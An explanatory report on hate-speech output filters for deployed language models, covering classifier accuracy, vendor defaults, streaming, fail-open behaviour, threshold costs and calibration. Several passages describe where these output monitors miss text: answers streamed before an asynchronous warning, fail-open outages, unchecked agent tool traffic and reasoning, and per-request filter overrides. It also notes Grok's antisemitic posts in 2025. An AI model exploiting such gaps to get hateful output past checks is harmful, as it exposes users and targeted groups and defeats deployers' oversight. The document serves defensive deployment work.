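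Following several policies at once is hard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that counted a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The models they were built from scored about 32%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. A classifier can score low on this test even if it is accurate on each policy. For example, one that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right for only 48% of texts.

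OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model's written reasoning is not fully reliable, since it may contain invented content or depart from the policy. This reasoning can help a reviewer find out why an answer was blocked, but the reviewer still has to check it against the policy.

### Where the training examples come from

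Developers need many examples of hate speech, but a random batch of 2,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic in 2022 would have contained only about three. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which texts people label next. In their experiment, the classifier scored 500,000 texts, and the researchers selected about 2,000. They took some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. After people labelled these texts, the researchers retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

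About 3.1% of the texts chosen this way were hateful. The random part of the sample was still important because it could include kinds of hate speech that a classifier might score near zero and so not select as either likely hate speech or uncertain cases.

OpenAI's researchers met the labellers regularly to discuss borderline cases and rewrite unclear instructions. For each category, auditors then checked ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5, because nearly everything in a random sample would have been harmless and easy to label. To find further mistakes, the researchers split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They audited a sample of the texts where score and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, they had all the disputed texts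 labelled again.

A classifier can learn misleading patterns even from correctly labeled examples. An early version of the classifier flagged the phrase "all immigrants" by itself, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. It also gave high scores to texts with a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

The template sentences that called people or objects selfish or foolish were meant to correct this kind of error. They showed the classifier that neither the name of a group nor an unkind word is enough to make a sentence hateful. These 69,000 synthetic examples account for the early rise in the classifier's AUPRC (a measure of accuracy over all possible thresholds) from 0.417 to 0.551. But the classifier got worse when the researchers added a much larger amount of synthetic text that people hadn't checked.

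OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers shows that the company still combines user data, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples. In it, OpenAI reports the same rise in AUPRC, but for an earlier version of the classifier. It gives no such comparison for the current version, so it is unclear how much the templates help today. OpenAI also says the current version is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages. The classifier accepts images but checks only text for hate.

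Other developers use similar methods. For ShieldGemma, Google started with about 134,000 mostly synthetic texts and reduced them to 15,000 for labelling, favouring uncertain cases. It then had a language model create new versions of some examples about a different group, such as another nationality, and gave each version the original label. This should make the classifier treat groups more evenly, though it assumes a remark is equally hateful whichever group it is about.

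For its guard model, IBM generated harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Granite Guardian* (2024) gives the example of someone asking how to smash a ball in tennis.

### Speed and cost

The table shows how long several classifiers take to process one text. Zaratiana and colleagues used texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens, which explains the ranges. The last two rows come from NVIDIA's tests, reported in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026).

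| Classifier | Kind | Size | Milliseconds per text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's small classifier | Encoder | 4 layers | 4 | Tillmann and colleagues |
| Classifier built on BERT | Encoder | 12 layers | 9 | Tillmann and colleagues |
| GLiGuard | Encoder | 0.3 billion parameters | 26–73 | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma | Guard model | 27 billion parameters | 85–314 | Zaratiana and colleagues |
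| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 8 billion parameters | 423–486 | Zaratiana and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 12 billion parameters | 44 | Singh and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3.5, without written reasoning | Policy-reading | 4 billion parameters | 33 | Singh and colleagues |

Comparing times from the same study is safest, because hardware and software differ between studies. These times are all for graphics processors, the chips that usually run language models. On an ordinary processor, IBM's small classifier takes 9 milliseconds, while the one built on BERT takes 64.

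ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of Qwen3Guard but faster, because it writes only one token. Qwen3Guard writes a short structured verdict, and each extra token requires another pass through the model. In *RealGuard* (2026), guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds to give a verdict, and writing an explanation added 218 to 245 milliseconds. Singh and colleagues found that written reasoning improved Nemotron's results on some tests but not on others.

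A filter that is fast on average can still be slow on occasional requests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a filter that turns a request into a vector and then applies a very simple classifier. The calculation took 38 milliseconds, including 35 to make the vector. The total time averaged 53 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred took more than 325.

Slow classifiers also need more hardware. Processing four texts at a time, one chip handled 133 texts a second with GLiGuard and 8 with Qwen3Guard. Written reasoning adds to the computing needed. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches, although this covers every kind of risk, not just hate speech.

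A deployer could also ask a general model, such as GPT or Claude, to judge each answer. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared how well 33 classifiers and general models spot harmful requests and answers in *BELLS-O*. The best in each group detected 93–96% of the harmful texts, but the specialised classifiers were typically about five times faster. Price depended more on how a model was hosted than on its group. The test of answers left out hate speech, so the study cannot show whether the two groups catch hateful answers equally well.

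### Adaptability and typical mistakes

Bigger classifiers aren't always more accurate. Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino tested several on four sets of harmful and harmless answers, using macro-F1, on which 100 is perfect. Qwen3Guard averaged 84.1, GLiGuard 82.7, Llama Guard 4 70.8, and ShieldGemma, the largest model tested, 66.5. GLiGuard is Fastino's own product, and the texts covered many kinds of harm besides hate.

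The classifiers also have different weaknesses that the averages don't show. On a test set designed to catch classifiers that flag harmless text because it looks harmful, GLiGuard scored 74.3, against 92.1 for Qwen3Guard. Zaratiana and colleagues say that GLiGuard still reacts too strongly to certain harmless words. OpenAI's early classifier made the same kind of mistake with "all immigrants".

Guard models with fixed categories have trouble detecting harms outside those categories. *SafePro* (2026) tested two models on unsafe instructions for AI agents doing professional work, in fields such as property and finance. On average, Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5%. The test wasn't specifically about hate speech, but a deployer whose rules protect an unusual group could have the same problem. A classifier that reads the deployer's policy is more likely to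 cope, though gpt-oss-safeguard, which works this way, still missed about half the cases.

Mistakes by gpt-oss-safeguard often result from the policy it is given. OpenAI warns in its guide that vague words such as "usually" and very long policies can cause confusion, and that each additional policy slightly lowers accuracy. It suggests using simple rules such as keyword matches for clear-cut cases, and gpt-oss-safeguard for satire, coded language and other borderline cases.

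OpenAI combines classifiers in a similar way for biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier checks everything, and Safety Reasoner examines only what the first one flags. This arrangement would make careful reading practical for hate speech, but the small classifier would need a low threshold. If it scored the landlord's notice too low, the better classifier would never receive it.

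## Where does the filter sit, and what happens when it flags an answer?

An output filter can run on the model provider's servers or in the deployer's own software. Some vendors withhold a flagged answer, while others only report a score and let the deployer decide what to do.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the landlord's chatbot runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When the landlord asks for a notice advertising a flat, the chatbot's software sends the request to Azure, where an input filter checks it. If the filter blocked the request, Azure would return an error and the landlord would get no answer. This request is harmless, so the model writes the notice about Ruritanians, and the output filter rates the notice.

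If the filter blocks the notice, Azure normally returns no text, only a label giving the content filter as the reason. With long answers, it occasionally returns part of the text, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The chatbot's software has to check for the label and decide what to show, or the landlord may see only an empty box.

Google returns an error when a filter on its Gemini models blocks something. The error code "safety" can mean that the filter blocked either the request or the answer, and Google's sample message asks the user to "modify your input and retry". This would be poor advice for the landlord, whose request was fine. According to Google, the filter on its cloud service gives the model no feedback about the block. So the model may well write the same notice again if the landlord retries.

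The last step is to log the check. OpenAI suggests using the scores for audit trails. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer recommends recording each check with an identifier for the request and the user, but leaving out the message itself unless there is a legal reason to keep it. Such a log shows how often the filter flags something, but somebody has to read the flagged text to find out whether the filter was right.

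That is difficult when the vendor does the blocking, because the deployer usually doesn't receive the blocked answer. Azure has a setting that reports the rating without blocking anything, but Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* says that customers need approval to use it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar "detect mode". AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends it for finding false positives and false negatives before the filter starts blocking.

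Agents, which are models that can operate other software, need checks in more places. If an agent posted the landlord's notice on a housing site, its final message might be "Your notice is online", which an output filter would not flag. Microsoft therefore offers two more checkpoints for agents, one for what the agent sends to a tool and one for what the tool returns. Both were still in preview in June 2026, and Azure runs them only if the deployer's settings include them.

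### What the deployer can do with a flagged answer

The simplest option is to show nothing, but users may then think the product is broken. A stock message, such as "I can't show this answer", avoids that. It can also make clear that the problem was with the answer, not the request.

The software can instead have the model generate another answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the second answer may be harmless. If one in ten answers to a request were hateful, and the attempts were independent, three attempts in a row would all be hateful only one time in a thousand. On Azure, a deployer can also request several answers at once, and the filter checks each one separately.

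Retrying is riskier when the user wants hate speech, because every attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss it. If the classifier misses one hateful text in ten, and the software makes four independent attempts that are all hateful, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The software therefore needs a low limit on retries, and it could skip them if the input filter has also flagged the request.

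A human reviewer can correct the classifier's mistakes but is too slow for a live conversation. Review makes more sense for text that nobody is waiting for, such as a batch of product descriptions.

OpenAI also suggests intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. One flag is weak evidence, since a student asking about wartime propaganda could trigger it. A deployer would do better to look for a pattern. Deployers also have to worry about their own accounts. OpenAI can return its scores inline, in the same reply as the model's answer. In the forum thread, a developer objected that by then the model has already processed the user's request, which could get the deployer banned. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff confirmed that inline scores don't stop the model from processing a request, and recommended checking requests beforehand with OpenAI's separate moderation service.

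### Filtering an answer while the user reads it

Chatbots often stream their answers, showing them piece by piece while the model is still writing. The deployer must then either delay the text or show some of it unchecked.

Suppose a model writes 200 characters a second and the answer is 2,000 characters long. If the filter waits for the whole answer, the user looks at a blank screen for ten seconds. If the filter holds back 200 characters at a time and needs a tenth of a second to check them, the first text appears after 1.1 seconds. A filter that runs alongside the stream adds no delay, but if it flags a passage 1,000 characters after the passage appears, the user has had five seconds to read it.

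OpenAI's inline scores arrive only after the model has finished its answer. A deployer who streams answers must therefore either hold the text back until then or show it as it is generated and possibly withdraw it. The deployer could also send the unfinished text to the separate moderation service every few sentences, which is free but takes more programming.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* compares Azure's two ways of streaming. By default, Azure collects a chunk of text, checks it, releases it and starts on the next. Microsoft estimates that filtering adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each checkpoint, and the user also has to wait for each chunk to fill. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting guide for a programming toolkit, says text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. Some users reported solving this by switching to Azure's other mode, the Asynchronous Filter.

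The Asynchronous Filter sends text to the user immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, after which the stream stops. The notice about Ruritanians is only 69 characters long, so the landlord could read and copy all of it before the warning came. Microsoft's sample log shows a similar delay when a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter for copyrighted text stops the stream after checking 991 characters that Azure has already sent.

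Microsoft strongly recommends that deployers who use the Asynchronous Filter act on its warnings, for example by removing flagged text from the screen. It suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. In 2024 Microsoft offered the Asynchronous Filter only to approved customers, but it is now open to all customers.

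AWS offers the same choice. Its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that asynchronous mode blocks the chunks that come after the filter has found a problem. Any hateful text already on screen stays there unless the deployer's software removes it.

Holding back small chunks shortens the delay, but the classifier has to score unfinished text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives 50 characters as the default interval for checking an agent's answer. The first 50 characters of the landlord's notice are "Ruritanians need not apply. They are dishonest and", which is enough to recognise the insult. The first 20 are "Ruritanians need not", which could also continue with "worry". A classifier that received each chunk alone would also lose context, like one that scores single sentences.

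Judging early can also cause false positives. A history lesson might begin, "Ruritanians are dishonest, the posters said, and this lie helped start a war." The first three words look like hate speech on their own. A filter that checked the whole sentence would be more likely to classify it correctly.

Classifiers can recover the context by rereading the whole answer at every check, but this takes more computation. For a 2,000-character answer checked every 50 characters, the classifier would run 40 times and read 41,000 characters in total, about 20 times the length of the answer. A classifier designed for streaming can avoid this rereading by keeping the results of its earlier calculations. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard works this way and classifies each token as the language model produces it.

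### What the vendors switch on by default

By default, deployers get a hate speech filter from Microsoft but not from Google. Microsoft applies its Medium threshold to both requests and answers. Google leaves the adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety", meaning its refusal training and other safety training. Only protections against what Google calls core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on.

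Amazon's customers choose how strict the filter is and whether it blocks hate or only detects it, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. The default strength in Amazon's control panel is medium, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* by Turbot, a firm that sells software for managing cloud services.

| | What the filter rates | Default for hate | Blocks or reports | Who can change it or switch it off |
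|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Confidence, from 0 to 1 | No scores unless the deployer requests them | Reports | The deployer decides how to use the scores |
| Microsoft | Severity: Safe, Low, Medium or High | Blocks Medium and High | Blocks | Customers can change the level, but need approval to switch the filter off or have it only report |
| Google | Probability, in four levels; on the cloud service also severity | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Blocks, once the deployer switches it on | The deployer, though Google restricts the cloud setting that reports without blocking |
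| AWS | Confidence, in four levels | Medium strength in the control panel, according to Turbot | Either | The deployer |
| Mistral | A score from 0 to 1 | No filter unless the deployer adds one | Custom guardrails block requests; a separate service reports scores for any text | The deployer |

IBM's filter has no severity scale, just one threshold for hate, abuse and profanity together.

Mistral's recommended option, custom guardrails, would not catch the landlord's notice, because they check only requests. To catch it, the deployer would have to send the model's answer to Mistral's separate moderation service and act on the score it returns.

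A "high" setting is strict on AWS and lenient on Azure. High strength on AWS blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence that it is hateful, while a High threshold on Azure blocks only the most severe hate. Microsoft's overview of these settings labels High "most restrictive" and Low "least restrictive", although the same table shows that Low flags more text. A school that chose High on Azure to get the strictest filter would let "All Ruritanians are ugly" through.

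Google's cloud customers can get different results from the same threshold, depending on where they set it. A threshold set in the control panel applies only to probability. A threshold set in code applies by default to both probability and severity, and the filter blocks the answer if either is high enough. In one of Google's sample results, an answer is rated "negligible" for probability of hate speech but "low", the higher rating, for severity. The strictest threshold would block that answer if set in code, but not if set in the control panel.

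Google's guide also contradicts itself about the default, which it gives as "off" for recent models but as medium in a code example further down. A deployer can settle such questions by sending the filter a few test sentences.

Large organisations may also want to control who can change the settings. Microsoft requires the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher to configure a filter. However, a program can override the normal filter for a single request by selecting a different existing one. Someone who audits only the normal settings could miss this.

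The same threshold can also flag different answers after the classifier behind it changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its classifier and warns that deployers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. Mistral gives a similar warning. Google doesn't update the adjustable cloud filter for a model version it has already released, so the risk there comes when the deployer moves to a new model.

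### When the check fails or misses part of the text

Classifiers sometimes crash or take too long. A system fails open if it then shows the answer unchecked, and fails closed if it withholds the answer.

Azure's filter fails open, which means that Microsoft still returns the model's answer if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The answer comes with an error message that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises deployers to check for this message. A deployer who doesn't may assume that every answer has passed the filter.

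Mistral lets deployers choose what happens when the classifier fails. With the "block_on_error" setting, its guardrails reject the request. OpenAI leaves the deployer's software to handle the failure, and that software may receive an error instead of the scores. OpenAI's sample code stops when this happens, but a carelessly written program could treat a missing score as a pass.

Whether a filter should fail open or closed depends on the product. Suppose the filter is down while a chatbot writes 6,000 answers, and 0.17% of them are hateful, as in OpenAI's traffic in 2022. Failing open would let through about ten hateful answers, while failing closed would withhold those ten and about 5,990 others. A children's reading app might accept withholding that many, but a benefits office whose clients need an answer the same day probably would not.

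A filter can also run without an error and still cause problems, for example by flagging a refusal. If the software then replaces the refusal with a stock message, the user loses the explanation. If it asks the model to try again, the new answer may be worse than the original refusal. A flag on the output doesn't by itself show that the model failed to refuse, though one developer in the forum thread interpreted it that way.

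Some text never reaches the classifier. OpenAI's inline check covers the data a model sends to tools and the results they return, when these are part of the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions. OpenAI's classifier doesn't accept audio, and Microsoft's filter skips text processed by audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. To check a transcript for hate speech, a deployer would have to send it to a classifier separately.

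In a chat on Azure, the input filter checks only the user's latest message for hate. This avoids rechecking earlier messages, but it could miss hostility that is clear only from the whole conversation. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter does not check reasoning, the working that some models write out before their answer. If a product shows this reasoning, users could see hate speech in it even when the filter has approved the answer.

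Agents can lose protection unintentionally. On Azure, an agent's own filter completely replaces the filter of the model it runs on. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose filter checks the user's request and the final answer for violence, but not the text that passes between the agent and its tools. The same gap in a hate speech filter would let the agent post the landlord's notice.

### What companies disclose about their own chatbots

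These guides are for deployers and don't cover whether OpenAI, Google and Microsoft use the same classifiers, thresholds or actions in their own chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. OpenAI has described its two-stage filtering for biology and self-harm, but not for hate speech. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI announced that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posts on X, but xAI didn't explain how.

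When a chatbot apologises and declines to answer, users can't easily tell whether the model was trained to refuse or a filter substituted a stock message, because the two can look identical. An answer that appears and then vanishes is a better sign of a filter, but users still can't tell from this which category or threshold was responsible.

This also limits what outside tests can show. Researchers often test models through developer services because they can send thousands of requests automatically. With Gemini's default settings, such a test measures the model without the adjustable hate speech filter. People using the Gemini app may get different results if Google filters answers there.

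## How is the threshold chosen, and what does it cost?

Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but blocks more harmless answers. The best setting depends on how rare hate speech is in the product and on which kind of mistake does more harm there.

### Counting the mistakes

The usual error measures are all calculated from counts of a filter's four outcomes: correct flags (true positives, TP), wrong passes (false negatives, FN), wrong flags (false positives, FP), and correct passes (true negatives, TN).

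precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful answers the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers the filter flags. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low.

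A hypothetical chatbot writes 10 million answers a day, of which one in 10,000 is hateful. That makes 1,000 hateful answers and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The table compares two hypothetical filters, each with 90% recall.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful answers caught | 900 | 900 |
| Hateful answers missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 99,990 | 9,999 |
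| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The first filter has a false positive rate of 1%, and 111 of every 112 answers it blocks are harmless. For the second filter, 11 of every 12 blocked answers are harmless. The deployer can't turn the first filter into the second by raising the threshold, because that would also lower recall. Cutting false positives to a tenth while still catching 900 hateful answers requires a better classifier.

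### Why test results look better

Suppose a researcher tests the first filter on 500 hateful and 500 harmless texts. It flags 450 of the hateful texts and 5 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 98.9% and its F1 is 0.94. The same filter had a precision of 0.9% in the chatbot. Its recall and false positive rate were the same in both cases, but precision and F1 also depend on prevalence.

Researchers have good reasons to include so much hate speech. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the invented chatbot would probably contain none. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts so that a model couldn't score well by flagging everything.

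Waibl and colleagues avoided the distortion by reporting recall and the false positive rate separately for a set of 1,400 requests, of which 1,100 were harmful. But the other 300 are too few to measure a very low false positive rate. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300, which would give it a measured false positive rate of zero.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested publicly available hate speech classifiers on realistic data and on two kinds of standard test data. For the realistic data, they had people label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The classifiers' average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic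 datasets and 87.2% on artificial test sentences.

This drop is partly because hate speech is rare, but also because the random tweets contained much more material that was rude without being hateful. In a typical sample of 20,000 tweets, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring ones were offensive but not hateful. The classifiers are old and the tweets were written by people, so these figures don't apply directly to chatbot filters.

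### What AUPRC says and leaves out

OpenAI publishes one accuracy figure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for each category of its current classifier. It is 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for hateful threats. The document reporting these figures is from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024.

AUPRC stands for "area under the precision-recall curve" and is essentially the same measure as average precision. To calculate it, one sorts the test texts from the highest score to the lowest and goes down the list. At each hateful text, one notes the precision so far, and at the end one averages these numbers:

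AUPRC ≈ (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of hateful texts, and P₁ is the precision at the first of them. If the order is hateful, hateful, harmless, hateful, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the AUPRC is 0.92. If the test set had ten harmless texts between the second and third hateful ones instead of one, the last precision would be 3/13 and the AUPRC would fall to 0.74, although the classifier is no worse.

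OpenAI's 0.790 therefore means that precision on OpenAI's test texts averages 79% across all levels of recall. It doesn't give the precision or recall at any particular threshold, so a deployer can't use it to work out how many harmless answers a filter will block. OpenAI took the test texts from public data, not from its models' traffic, and the document doesn't give the share that were hateful. That share matters because a classifier that assigned scores at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to it. The figure for threats may be lower partly because threats are rarer in the test set.

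### How often deployed models write hate speech

Deployers need to know how common hate speech is in real use, and OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, classified the last answer in each as hateful or not. It labelled as hateful 11.4 answers per 100,000 from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. These rates range from about one in 8,800 answers to one in 2,600.

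The next table gives the precision of the two invented filters at different levels of prevalence, still with a recall of 90%.

| Source of the texts | Hateful texts per 100,000 | Precision, 1% false positive rate | Precision, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbot | 10 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 11.4 | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 3.4% | 26% |
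| OpenAI's traffic in 2022 | 170 | 13% | 61% |
| Random tweets in 2022 | 700 | 39% | 86% |
| Test set that is half hate speech | 50,000 | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The ChatGPT figures are approximate. The rates varied from week to week, and they exclude business customers and developers' products, which is the traffic that deployers filter. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) points out that the figures also describe ChatGPT as a whole, including its other safeguards. The model alone may write more hate speech than the figures indicate.

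The judging model also makes mistakes, which matter more when hate speech is rare. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relationship between the rate that a judge reports and the true rate:

reported rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

If the judge had a recall of 90% and wrongly flagged just 0.02% of harmless answers, the 39 reported cases would correspond to only about 21 real ones. Feng and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of texts labelled by hand. Their method is much harder to apply to hate speech in ChatGPT's answers, which is so rare that measuring a false positive rate of 0.02% requires tens of thousands of labelled answers.

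OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives an example of such mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored worse on hate than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

Estimates made before release can also be very inaccurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated the rate of hateful answers at about 20 per 100,000 and predicted that other safeguards would make the rate lower in use. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate nearly twice the estimate.

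System cards also report results on prompts chosen to be difficult, which are easy to mistake for how often models produce hate speech in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave hateful answers to 5.7% of such prompts, about 150 times its rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. Comparing models over time is also hard, partly because OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests when it released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026.

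### Working out the threshold from the costs

Suppose for now that the score p is the true probability that an answer is hateful. Let C_FN be the cost of showing a hateful answer and C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless one. Showing the answer has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

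p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold, a result that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Elkan. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, which the deployer has to estimate.

For a children's tutor, one hateful answer might be as bad as 50 wrongful blocks. The threshold is then a 1/51 probability of being hateful, or about 0.02, so the filter should block some answers that are very probably harmless.

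A writing tool for novelists has adult users who may want to create a bigoted character, and a wrongful block interrupts their work. If a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) has a worked example with the same threshold.

The formula doesn't work for a hate speech researcher who is generating examples to train a classifier. It assumes that blocking real hate speech does no harm, but this user needs it. For them, a correct block does more harm than a miss, so no threshold is right. The tool should report scores without blocking anything, and its deployer can control the risk by limiting who has access.

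The costs also show whether a filter is worth having. Hu calculates the average cost per text, with a wrongful block counting as 1, as

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the prevalence, λ is how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful block, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. If the invented chatbot were a children's tutor with λ = 50, having no filter would cost 50,000 a day. The filter with the 1% false positive rate would cost 104,990, and the one with the 0.1% rate 14,999. The first filter, at its current threshold, is therefore worse than nothing. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, though, even that filter would cut the cost from 1,000,000 to 199,990.

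Hu's tests show that the best classifier can depend on what share of texts are harmful. Qwen2.5-32B was the most accurate model on the balanced test set, missing 9% of harmful texts and flagging 19% of harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% but flagged only 10% of harmless texts. If missing a harmful text is as bad as flagging a harmless one, OLMo was the best choice when no more than 5% of texts were harmful. At one in 10,000, having no filter would be better still. Filters probably flag fewer ordinary answers by mistake than they did Hu's harmless texts, some of which were written to look harmful.

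### Scores that are not true probabilities

The threshold formula works only if the classifier is calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are hateful. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that without calibration, a threshold based on costs doesn't guarantee the expected error rates.

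Many classifiers are overconfident. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 37 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, the worst of the six general models in Hu's main comparison. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found overconfidence in nine guard models too, and their calibration depended on which language model wrote the answers.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logit by a number T before converting it into a score. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled texts. For Hu's models, the best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original level. With T = 2.7, the logit of the landlord's notice about Ruritanians falls from 1.58 to 0.59, and its score from 0.83 to 0.64. Scaling doesn't change the order of the texts or the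 verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but at the novelist's threshold of 0.8 the filter would now let the notice through.

Even a calibrated score is correct only at the prevalence it was calibrated for. *Classifier Calibration* gives a correction for when blocking a harmless text and missing a hateful one are equally bad. If the ratio of hateful to harmless texts was r in training and is r′ in use, the threshold should be r / (r + r′). For a classifier trained on equal numbers of each and used on the invented chatbot, r is 1 and r′ is 1/9,999, so the threshold is 0.9999. The following thresholds also account for how bad each error is for the two products.

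| Costs | Threshold if calibrated on the chatbot's traffic | Threshold if calibrated on half hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Children's tutor: a miss is 50 times as bad | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| Both mistakes equally bad | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Novelist's tool: a wrongful block is 4 times as bad | 0.8 | 0.99997 |

A deployer who applied the tutor's threshold of 0.02 to the second kind of score would block far too much. People can check for this by reading a few hundred flagged answers. If the scores are calibrated, each flagged answer has at least a 2% chance of being hateful, so precision should be at least 2%. If precision is well below that, the scores are too high for that traffic.

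A deployer can also choose a threshold without calibrated scores, by trying many on labelled texts and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. But the texts have to reflect real traffic, and missed hate speech is hard to find there. In the invented example, only one in about 99,000 unflagged answers is hateful.

The search takes less work if high-scoring answers are sampled more often. An answer that is ten times as likely to be sampled then counts a tenth as much in the totals. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that combines this kind of sampling with a language model's labels to produce daily estimates. The system still needs some human labels to check the model's.

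### When the vendor updates the classifier

Even an upgrade that improves the classifier can leave a deployer needing a new threshold. Suppose a vendor corrects its classifier's overconfidence with T = 2.7. A novelist's tool with a threshold of 0.8 would start showing texts it used to block, including the landlord's notice. To keep the old behaviour, the deployer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.63. The software would give no warning of this, because it would still receive a number between 0 and 1.

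An update can also raise the false positive rate. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% in the invented chatbot, the filter would block 9,999 more harmless answers a day. The number of flags would nearly double, and the deployer could easily mistake this for a rise in hate speech.

Changing the language model has a similar effect, even if the classifier stays the same. Hateful answers in ChatGPT became more than three times as common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The precision of a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have risen from 9% to 25%.

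Deployers can detect changes in the classifier by regularly rescoring a fixed set of labelled texts. A few hundred texts would be enough to detect a general shift in the scores, but too few to detect a rise in false positives from 0.1% to 0.2%. To detect that, the deployer also has to track the share of all answers that the filter flags and read a sample of the flagged answers when that share jumps. OpenAI's sample code requests "omni-moderation-latest", which presumably refers to the current version. Requesting the dated version instead should prevent an unannounced switch as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

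## How well do filters catch hate speech written by language models?

The best classifiers catch 80–90% of openly hateful text from older language models, but they also flag a lot of harmless text about the targeted groups. The classifiers miss far more when the hostility is implicit. The main studies contain almost no hate speech from current models, so they can't show how well filters catch it.

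### Eight classifiers on text from six models

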